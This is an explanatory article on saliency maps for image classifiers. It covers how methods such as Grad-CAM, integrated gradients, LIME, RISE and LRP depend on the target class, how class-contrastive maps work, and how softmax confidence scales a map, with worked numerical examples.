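# How saliency maps depend on the predicted class, and who can read them

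## What does a saliency map show, and what is its target class?

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or an attribution map, is a picture that gives each part of an input a score for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. Most work on saliency maps concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph or a medical scan to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually lay the map over the image in colour, often with red for the highest scores. The map is a post-hoc explanation, which means that it is computed after training and does not change the model.

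A classifier with a thousand classes produces a thousand scores for a photograph, and each score can have its own saliency map. A map's target class is the class whose score it explains. Usually nobody picks the target class by hand, and the software fills in the class that the model predicted.

### From pixels to confidence

An image enters the network as numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Each layer transforms these numbers, and the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. For example, a classifier with three classes might give an image the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for bird. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to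 28.5, so the probabilities are roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, here cat, and the model's confidence is 0.705. The true class is the one the image belongs to, and it isn't used in this calculation. If the photograph shows a dog, the model has misclassified it.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 103, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 3, 2 and 0, so confidence measures a class's lead over the other classes and is a poor measure of how much evidence the image contains. The probabilities must also sum to one, so the listed classes share all of the probability even when none of them fits the image well. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a confident error by VGG-16, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s, which classified an octopus on the sea floor as an eel with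 a probability of 70%.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time on images to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. A single image, such as the octopus, cannot show whether a model is calibrated. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and the other trained on images altered to fool it. The comparison used 2,000 photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. On these photographs, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a mean confidence of 0.89 and its counterpart 0.56, so networks with equal accuracy can have very different confidence. These figures don't show which network is better calibrated,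 because the selection left out all errors.

### How the main families make a map

The input gradient measures how much a class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the pixels can be ranked by the size of their weights. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a given image a linear function approximates its score, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. For colour images, the paper uses the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels at each pixel. The resulting map therefore shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not the direction of the effect.

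*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016, revised 2019) describes a method for convolutional networks that stops the backward pass earlier. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, a coarse grid that records where the filter responded. Grad-CAM takes the channels of the last convolutional layer and computes the derivative of one class's logit with respect to every cell. The average derivative over a channel becomes that channel's weight. The method then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because these probably belong to other categories in the image, and because without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. In the VGG networks the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software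 stretches to the size of the image, producing the soft blobs that most readers associate with saliency maps.

Integrated gradients can give credit to an input that affects the output even where the plain gradient is zero. Suppose a function of one variable rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares the input with a baseline, usually a black picture for images. The method averages the gradient over small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is one half and the difference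 is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The credits of all pixels always add up to the class score for the image minus the class score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Take a function that returns the smaller of two variables, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the first variable with the whole change in output. Another method, which moves the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averages over both orders, credits each with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is "somewhat subjective". Later variants keep the same scheme, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, sorts them by whether they change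 the baseline, the path or both. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a pixel's attribution as its contribution to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline.

Masking methods need no gradients. They hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and record how a class's probability changes. Zeiler and Fergus used this idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which patches are visible. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients make up the map.

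RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) masks the image with random grids instead of superpixels. It switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal chance, enlarges the grid into a soft mask and multiplies the image by it. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. If we ignore the soft edges, a pixel's score is the mean class probability over the masks that leave it visible (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020). A region with no influence on the class therefore scores about the average over all masks, whereas integrated gradients would give it zero.

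These methods are still relevant. In 2022, Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine methods on twelve convolutional networks. They found that Grad-CAM and RISE were among the best three on all four of their measures, and suggested that progress since 2017 might have stalled.

### Where the target class comes in

Each of these methods needs a target class. The input gradient is the derivative of one class's score, Grad-CAM starts its backward pass at one class's logit, integrated gradients add up the gradients of one class's output, and a masking method records one class's probability. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, includes the class in its notation for the map and allows the score to be either a logit or a softmax probability. The gradients of the two behave differently because a probability also depends on the other classes' logits. *Explaining What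 Machines See* (2025), a survey of methods for object detection, likewise describes RISE using the probability of a target class.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how the choice of target class changes the map. They gave Inception, a Google network, a picture for which its top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and computed a LIME map for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the map for electric guitar picked out the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Petsiuk and colleagues did something similar with a photograph of two birds. Their classifier gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%. These scores add up to more than 100%, so the network evidently scored each class separately instead of using a softmax over all of them. The map for "person" had most of its weight on the left-hand bird. In both cases, a map for the top class alone would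 not have shown which part of the picture produced the runner-up's score. Some methods produce maps that barely change with the class, but all except a few of them still require a target class.

Saliency maps in papers and software usually explain the highest-scoring class by default. Simonyan and colleagues displayed maps for this class, as did Sundararajan and colleagues for their object-recognition network and Petsiuk and colleagues on ImageNet. The open-source library pytorch-grad-cam uses the highest-scoring category for each image in a batch if the user names no target, according to its documentation page *Introduction*. The library's download page, PyPI's *grad cam*, describes the target as the specific scalar output to explain, typically that of one category. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, also defaults to the class with the largest logit. The code of aitlas, a toolbox for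 satellite images, looks up the top class separately for each image. Ten scans in a row may therefore come with maps for several different classes, and the colours alone do not show which class each map explains.

The default also means that the model's errors choose the target. For the octopus, an automatic map explains "eel".

### A Grad-CAM map by hand

Suppose a picture has a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the last convolutional layer has only two channels, each with two by two cells. Channel A1 responds to the cat and channel A2 to the dog. In this example, averaging the derivatives gives weights of 2 for A1 and −1 for A2 when the target class is cat, and −1 for A1 and 2 for A2 when it is dog.

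| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel A2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Target cat: 2 × A1 − 1 × A2 | 8 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Cat map, negatives set to zero | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Target dog: −1 × A1 + 2 × A2 | −4 | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Dog map, negatives set to zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat map, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dog map, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

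Both maps use the same channels and differ only in their weights. With cat as the target, the cells on the right-hand side count against the class (−3 and −1), but the finished map shows them as zeros, so a reader cannot tell them from cells that had no influence.

The last two rows show the maps after they are scaled for display. To use the full range of colours, the software scales each map separately so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Here it divides the cat map by 8 and the dog map by 6, so both reach the same deepest red. A cat map with values a tenth as large, 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 8 and 4, would look identical to the original.

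The simplest network with these weights shows how much this can hide. It multiplies the sum of each channel by its weight and adds the results. The cells of A1 sum to 6 and those of A2 to 4, so the cat's logit is 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 and the dog's is −6 + 2 × 4 = 2. Softmax then gives the cat 99.75% and the dog 0.25%, but the dog map still peaks in the same red as the cat map. Dividing both maps by 8 would preserve the difference in their values, with the dog map peaking at 0.75, but the maps would still compare contributions to logits, not probabilities.

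Colour conventions also vary. By default, MONAI inverts the scale, so that the largest value becomes 0 and the smallest 1. The cat map would then have 0 and 1 in the top row and 0.5 and 1 in the bottom row, and anyone who assumed that high numbers marked important regions would read it backwards. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign when they mapped a network that grades diabetic eye disease, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions came out green and the interiors red, a difference in sign that a map of absolute values would not have shown.

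### Faithful, aligned, well localised

Whether a saliency map is good depends on the standard. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model used. Alignment is how well it agrees with what a knowledgeable person would point to. Localisation is how much it overlaps a region that people have marked as the object or the disease.

A saliency map can faithfully show what a classifier relied on without matching what a person would point to or where the object is. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. When it labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, the LIME map highlighted the background. The map is faithful because the prediction depended on the snow, but anyone who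 knows dogs would point to the animal, and a box drawn round the husky would contain little of the highlighted area.

Conversely, a map can localise an object passably without being faithful to any classifier. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a finding that a Gaussian blob, a bright spot that fades outwards, reaches about 52% accuracy on ImageNet's localisation test, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The blob is made without a model, so it cannot be faithful to one. Good localisation does not guarantee alignment either. In the pointing game, a common localisation test, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box round the object. A map that peaks on a bird's tail passes, even if a birdwatcher would identify the species by its beak.

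Localisation is a popular test because bounding boxes are easy to obtain. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that it can penalise correct maps. If a network recognises a car partly by the road, a correct map marks the road and scores lower for it. They proposed two direct tests of faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels in order of their importance on the map and tracks how fast the class probability falls. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order and tracks how fast the probability rises. On ImageNet with ResNet50, their method, RISE, did better than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.108 against 0.123, where lower is better) and insertion (0.727 against 0.677, where higher is better). In the pointing game on another dataset, with the same architecture, CAM, Grad-CAM's close predecessor, narrowly beat RISE, with 90.6% against 88.9%. Because the datasets differ, this only hints that the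 tests can rank the same methods differently.

Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that deletion may lower the score simply because an image full of holes resembles nothing in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that an oval patch on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. Both problems stem from the lack of a known correct map to compare against. When a map of the octopus looks odd, the classifier may have used odd features, or it may have used sensible ones that the method has shown incorrectly. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate these two cases, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Axioms can rule out certain faults in the method, but they don't establish that a particular map is right.

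### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

Alignment is defined relative to someone with domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject the model classifies, such as birds or chest X-rays. It is distinct from knowledge of machine learning. A radiologist can recognise pneumonia on a scan without knowing any machine learning, while the engineer who trained the network may be unable to. A lay reader is someone without domain knowledge of the task, so a radiologist is a lay reader of saliency maps from a model that classifies warblers.

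Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants for both kinds of knowledge, in different experiments. In one experiment, two classifiers sorted documents into Christianity and atheism, and the explanations highlighted words instead of pixels. One classifier relied on accidents of the training data, including header words such as "Posting" and "Host". It scored higher than a cleaned-up version on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on fresh web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning compared the explanations side by side and were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world, because they only needed to know that words like "Host" have nothing to do with atheism.

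The participants in the wolf and husky experiment were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They were chosen because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations, which are features that accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it. Before seeing the maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might use. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow or the background. There was no comparison group, and the students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so a second look may account for part of the change. The task also required little domain knowledge, since anyone can tell a dog from snow, whereas reading a chest X-ray takes training.

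## Do the maps for different classes differ?

Class sensitivity is how much a saliency map changes when the target class changes but the input stays the same. If a network uses different parts of a photograph for "cat" and for "dog", a faithful method should produce different maps. Some popular methods produce the same map for every class, and others produce different maps only in certain networks or layers.

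### The human test behind Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that a good visual explanation is finely detailed and class-discriminative, meaning that it picks out the target class in the image. Their main example is a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat (a striped domestic cat). In VGG-16, Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat when the target class was "tiger cat" and only the dog when it was "boxer". Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, gave much sharper pictures, but these were nearly identical for the two classes.

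To test this on people, the researchers took photographs with exactly two labelled categories from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes, and made a separate picture for each category. They showed these pictures, without the photograph, to 43 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chose which of the two categories each one depicted. The four techniques tested were guided backpropagation, deconvolution, and each of these multiplied pixel by pixel by the Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM alone was not tested. Each technique covered 90 pairs of image and category, with nine ratings per pair. Workers named the right category in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation alone and in 61.23% with its Grad-CAM product. For deconvolution, the figures were 53.33% and 60.37%.

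A method that ignores the class should score about 50%, because it produces the same picture for both categories, and a worker who gives the same answer twice is right once and wrong once. Both older methods scored close to that. Grad-CAM clearly added information about the class, although the workers still got nearly four in ten wrong. The test used broad categories, whose objects usually appear in different places, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM can distinguish a tiger cat from another kind of cat.

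In a second comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues tested how faithfully the maps reflect the network's behaviour. They covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how the class score changed, and correlated these changes with each method's map. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's maps were more faithful, but both correlations were weak.

### Why some methods lose the class

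Networks of this kind apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, after most layers. The true gradient passes backwards through a ReLU only where the value going forwards was positive. Deconvolution drops that rule and sets negative values in the backward signal to zero. Guided backpropagation applies both rules. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) traced both the sharp pictures and the loss of information about the class to setting negative backward values to zero.

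A two-pixel example shows how this happens. A two-pixel image is a pair of numbers, so we can draw it as an arrow. Suppose the image points east. Each filter is also an arrow, and it responds if it points within 90 degrees of the image. Suppose four filters of equal length respond, at 60 and 20 degrees south of east and at 20 and 60 degrees north of east. Class P weights them +1, −1, +1 and −1, in that order, and class Q has the opposite signs. The true gradient is the sum of the weighted filters, which points due south for P and due north for Q. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so P keeps two filters whose sum points 20 degrees south of east, and Q keeps two whose sum points 20 degrees north of east. The maps for the two classes are now similar instead of opposite, and both resemble the image.

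Nie and colleagues proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image for every class, while the true gradient returns noise. A random network has learned nothing about cats, so a sharp cat in the map can't be evidence of how the network classifies. Deconvolution also returns noise in this small network, but it starts to recover the image once the network includes max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. After training, the learned filters drop patches without edges, but the map still barely depends on the class. In a trained VGG-16, the signals that run back to the image from any two neurons of the first fully connected layer are almost the same, so it hardly matters which of these neurons a class relies on.

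They picked two classes at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the distance between the two maps. The plain gradient maps changed far more than those of the other two methods, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. In the trained network, the deconvolution maps changed slightly more than the guided backpropagation maps, which matches the order of the two methods' scores with the Turk workers. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two hardly changed.

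Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) loses information about the class for a different reason. It starts with the target class's score and passes it backwards through the network, with each neuron dividing its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. A common variant counts only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) pointed out in *When Explanations Lie* that each layer in this variant multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

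For example, suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one third to the other neuron in that layer. Class P starts with all the relevance on the left (1, 0), and class Q with all of it on the right (0, 1). After one layer, P has (0.667, 0.333) and Q has the reverse. After five layers, P has (0.502, 0.498) and Q has (0.498, 0.502), so a reader could not tell the two maps apart.

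Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the true class and a random class on 200 ImageNet images, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Some methods scored very close to 1, meaning their maps barely changed with the class, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and LIME avoid this fault because they either use real gradients or rely only on the network's inputs and outputs. DeepLIFT modifies the backward pass, as the faulty methods do, but avoids the fault because it lets positive and negative contributions mix. The researchers suggest that the fault went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard test photographs contain one object each, so nobody had a reason to make a map for a second class.

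Neither theory covers both families. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) argues that all these methods filter out negative terms during the backward pass, which aligns the map more closely with the input image. The paper proposes reading the maps as the input information that the network used, instead of as scores for pixels. That may explain why such maps do well in deletion tests, but it doesn't make them any better at explaining why the network chose one class over another.

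### The husky and the flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin argues that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it, so the same region can be given as the explanation for both classes.

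She then objects to the habit of showing a map only for the correct class. If the maps for all the other classes look the same, the reader would have seen the same picture whatever the network predicted, even if the network were always wrong. But a reader who sees only the map for "husky", with the husky highlighted, will tend to think well of both the method and the classifier.

One photograph isn't enough to tell how often maps for different classes look alike. Rudin's explanation, that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, fits guided backpropagation much better than Grad-CAM. Some of the resemblance may also come from scaling each map separately. Rudin's objection to showing a map for only one class still holds, because readers can't tell whether a map depends on the class without seeing one for another class.

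### How often Grad-CAM and its relatives fail

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) systematically compared maps for different classes, using Grad-CAM, four methods derived from it and their own new method. They sampled 1,000 validation images per network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they made maps for the two highest-scoring classes, marked the top 5% of pixels in each, and computed the share of marked pixels that the two maps had in common. Two random selections of that size would share about 5% of their pixels.

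They then tested whether the median overlap was below 50%. A p-value under 0.05 therefore means that the two maps typically share less than half of their most important pixels, which is a lenient standard. A p-value near 1 means that the overlaps tended to lie above half. These are the results for networks trained on ImageNet:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation layer |
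|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM, which was introduced as class-discriminative, passed only in DenseNet, and only at one of two layers. This result and the original one can both be true, because Selvaraju and colleagues compared two objects in one photograph, whereas the top two classes for an ImageNet photograph are often two names for the same object.

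The DenseNet columns come from the same network and differ only in the layer used. On average, fewer than 20 channels of the last convolutional layer were active for a class, against roughly a thousand in the normalisation layer that follows it. Williamson and colleagues conclude that a few selective channels produce distinct maps. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because the normalisation layer also collects features from all the layers before it. It does show that the choice of layer, which most users never change, can determine whether the map depends on the class. Retraining DenseNet five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, did not change the result for the convolutional layer.

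Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Score-CAM passed on ResNet, even though Williamson and colleagues remark that its maps were often visually identical or absent in their ResNet examples. An empty map could lower the overlap without marking anything specific to a class. CASE's success isn't surprising, because it is designed to remove what a class shares with competing classes. The test also pools all pairs of classes, so an 80% overlap counts against a method as much for two terrier breeds as for an aeroplane and a barbell. It covers only convolutional networks and correctly classified images.

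### When two maps should be the same

In the earlier example, with a cat on the left of the picture and a dog on the right, the network might have a third class, tiger cat, with weights of 1.8 for channel A1 and −0.9 for A2. These are nine tenths of the cat's weights, as one might expect if the network recognises both classes by the same features. The weighted sums for the four cells are 7.2, −2.7, 3.6 and −0.9. The finished, rescaled map is 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, which is identical to the cat's.

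The logits are 8 for cat, 7.2 for tiger cat and 2 for dog, so the model gives cat 69% and tiger cat 31%. The two maps don't account for this difference, but neither is wrong. Both scores come from the left-hand side of the image, in the same proportions, and the classes differ only in how strongly they respond to it. Similarly, if a network tells two dog breeds apart by the head, a faithful map for either breed will mark the head.

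When two classes have similar maps, we can test whether the maps are wrong by covering the region they share and measuring both classes' scores. Blanking out the top-left cell lowers the cat logit by 8 and the tiger cat logit by 7.2, so both maps mark it correctly. If covering Rudin's dog left the "flute" score unchanged, the flute map would be wrong. We can reject guided backpropagation without this test, because it produces much the same map even when the network's weights are random.

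### Maps of the difference

A contrastive map shows what favours one class over one or more rivals. The simplest method is to subtract the rival's weights from the target's. For cat against tiger cat, this leaves weights of 0.2 and −0.1, and the rescaled map is again 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. This is correct, because the cat's lead comes from the same cells as its score.

Subtraction becomes more useful when the classes differ in some feature. Suppose the network has a third channel that responds to stripes, with a value of 2 in the bottom-left cell and zero elsewhere. This channel has a weight of 1 for tiger cat and zero for cat and dog. The tiger cat logit rises to 9.2, so tiger cat becomes the predicted class with a confidence of 77%.

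| Weighted sums before negatives are set to zero | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | −3 | 4 | −1 |
| Tiger cat | 7.2 | −2.7 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Tiger cat minus cat | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| CASE, tiger cat against cat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CASE, cat against dog | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The ordinary map for tiger cat still peaks at the top left, like the map for cat, but the subtracted map peaks at the bottom left, where the stripes are.

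CASE works as follows:

1. Count how often the network confuses the target class with each other class on a set of validation images, and take the three most frequent as contrast classes.
2. Compute the derivative of the target's logit with respect to every cell of every channel in the chosen layer. Call the result g. Do the same for each contrast class and average these into c.
3. Remove from g the part that lies along c, which leaves g − (g·c / c·c) c.
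4. Multiply the remainder by the channels, add up over the channels, set negative values to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

With cat as the only contrast class for tiger cat, g is (1.8, −0.9, 1) and c is (2, −1, 0). The fraction in step 3 is 4.5 / 5 = 0.9, so CASE leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1), which contains only the stripes.

The same formula can fail. Without the stripes channel, the tiger cat's gradient is a multiple of the cat's, so the remainder is zero and the map is blank. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for this problem and found no remainder smaller than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. But a remainder of one thousandth of the gradient would have passed their check, and rescaling would have displayed it in full colour.

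Step 3 can also go wrong when the two classes' gradients oppose each other. For cat against dog, g is (2, −1) and c is (−1, 2), so the fraction is −0.8 and step 3 adds part of the dog's gradient instead of removing it. This leaves (1.2, 0.6), so the dog's cells, which counted against the cat, now appear as evidence for it (last row of the table). Plain subtraction gives weights of 3 and −3, so the dog's cells don't appear as evidence for the cat. The method reduces this risk by choosing rivals that the network often confuses with the target class, since such classes are more likely to have similar gradients.

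Wang and Wang observe in *Why Not Other Classes?* that features important for one class may also be important for others. Their class-contrastive backpropagation takes the target class's gradient and subtracts an average of the other classes' gradients, weighted by those classes' probabilities. Starting the backward pass at the softmax probability instead of the logit gives the same result, up to a scale factor. Because the weights are probabilities, the classes that count most in the average depend on the image. In the striped example, cat gets 99.75% of the weight and dog the rest, so the map is almost identical to the "tiger cat minus cat" row. CASE always compares a class with the same set of other classes, which may not include the actual runner-up for a given image.

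Other methods choose the comparison differently. Selvaraju and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradient to highlight the regions that count against a class. In the example, reversing the cat's weights marks the dog. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) builds the contrast into Grad-CAM by weighting the channels with the gradient of a loss function, the quantity that training reduces. *DiffCAM Data Driven Saliency Maps by Capturing Feature Differences* (2025) replaces the rival class with a reference group of real examples, which may belong to the same class as the image.

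Contrasting the maps for different classes cannot restore information that the underlying method has destroyed. Researchers tried to repair LRP by subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the target class. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps still converged, so the subtraction is between two nearly equal maps. For a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel in VGG-16, the total difference between the two LRP maps was 0.000371.

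### What a contrast costs in faithfulness

Williamson and colleagues ran a short form of the deletion test, hiding only the top 5% of pixels. In ResNet-50, confidence fell by an average of 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, but the difference was not significant. In DenseNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. In ConvNeXt, CASE (0.205) did better than Ablation-CAM (0.170) and LayerCAM (0.169). In VGG-19, CASE (0.132) did worse than LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE in VGG-19, but their table shows a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++ (0.102).

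They explain the VGG result by saying that the features that distinguish a class from others are not always the ones that contribute most to its score. The results for the striped cat support this. Hiding the top-left cell, where the ordinary map peaks, lowers the confidence in tiger cat from 77% to 2%. Hiding the bottom-left cell, where the contrastive maps peak, lowers it only to 25%, so the ordinary map does better on a deletion test. But cat overtakes tiger cat when the bottom left is hidden, while tiger cat still leads by two logits when the top left is hidden. Each map correctly shows a different fact about the network, and a test that tracks one class's confidence measures only part of what a contrastive map is meant to show.

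The same measure can also make a contrastive method look better than it is. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that all of Wang and Wang's results are measured by the class probability, and that a map computed from the probability should be expected to score better on this measure than one computed from the logit. The original paper also made no large comparison with other contrastive methods. The review accepts the reason that many of those methods look for ways to change an image into another class, or work only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Williamson and colleagues likewise compared CASE only with methods related to Grad-CAM. These studies don't show which contrastive method is the most faithful.

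### Merging the top classes into one map

Rammuni Silva and Bird (2023), in *FM-G-CAM*, object to single-class maps because these leave out the rest of the prediction. Their method puts several classes, usually the top three or five, into one picture. It computes the weighted sum of channels for each class, as Grad-CAM does. At every point it keeps only the highest sum and sets the others to zero. It then divides all the values by the square root of the sum of their squares, removes any remaining negatives, and gives each class its own colour.

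For the striped cat with three classes, this assigns the top-left cell to cat (8), the bottom-left cell to tiger cat (5.6) and both right-hand cells to dog (6 and 2). A reader sees at once that different parts of the picture favour different classes, and that tiger cat has the highest value where the stripes are. All the classes share one scale, so their values can be compared, unlike those in separate Grad-CAM maps.

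However, a merged map shows only the strongest class at each point. The top-left cell contributes 7.2 to the tiger cat's logit, more than any other cell, but the merged map labels it only as cat. Without the stripes channel, tiger cat disappears from the map, despite its probability of 31%. Dog keeps half of the cells in both versions, although its probability is 0.2% or less. The coloured areas therefore don't indicate how likely the model considers each class. Rammuni Silva and Bird support their method with worked examples, including chest X-rays. Such examples can show that a merged map is informative, but not how much of the model's evidence it leaves out.

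## How does the model's confidence enter the map?

A model's confidence in a class can affect the saliency map for that class, depending on which score the software uses to compute the map, although the map's colours don't show how probable the class is. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from a class's logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, mention implementations that use the softmax probability instead. Two programs can therefore produce different Grad-CAM maps for the same class, photograph and network.

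### The gradient of a probability

Let z_c be the logit of the target class c, and p_c its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln p_c = z_c − ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

where k runs over all classes. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, taken with respect to either the pixels or the cells of a layer. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of ln p_c is ∇p_c divided by p_c, so multiplying through by p_c gives

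∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k)

The sum still includes the target class. Taking the target out of it leaves

∇p_c = p_c (1 − p_c) (∇z_c − Σ_k≠c r_k ∇z_k), with r_k = p_k / (1 − p_c)

The last bracket is Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' logit gradients. Each rival's weight, r_k, is its share of the probability not assigned to the target. With logits of 3, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and bird, cat has a probability of 0.705. Of the remaining 0.295, dog has 88% and bird 12%, so the dog's gradient counts about seven times as much as the bird's.

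### Confidence and the size of the map

The factor p_c (1 − p_c) is a single number that multiplies the whole map. It is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.0099 at 0.99. Once the target's probability passes 0.5, the values in the raw map therefore shrink as confidence rises. At 0.99 they are about a twenty-fifth of what they would be at 0.5 with the same bracket. They shrink because a slight change to the image hardly moves a probability that is already near 1, not because there is less evidence for the class.

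The factor falls again as the probability drops below one half. A classifier with 1,000 classes may predict a class with a probability of only 0.1, which gives a factor of 0.09, the same as a probability of 0.9. A faint raw map can therefore come from either a very high or a very low probability.

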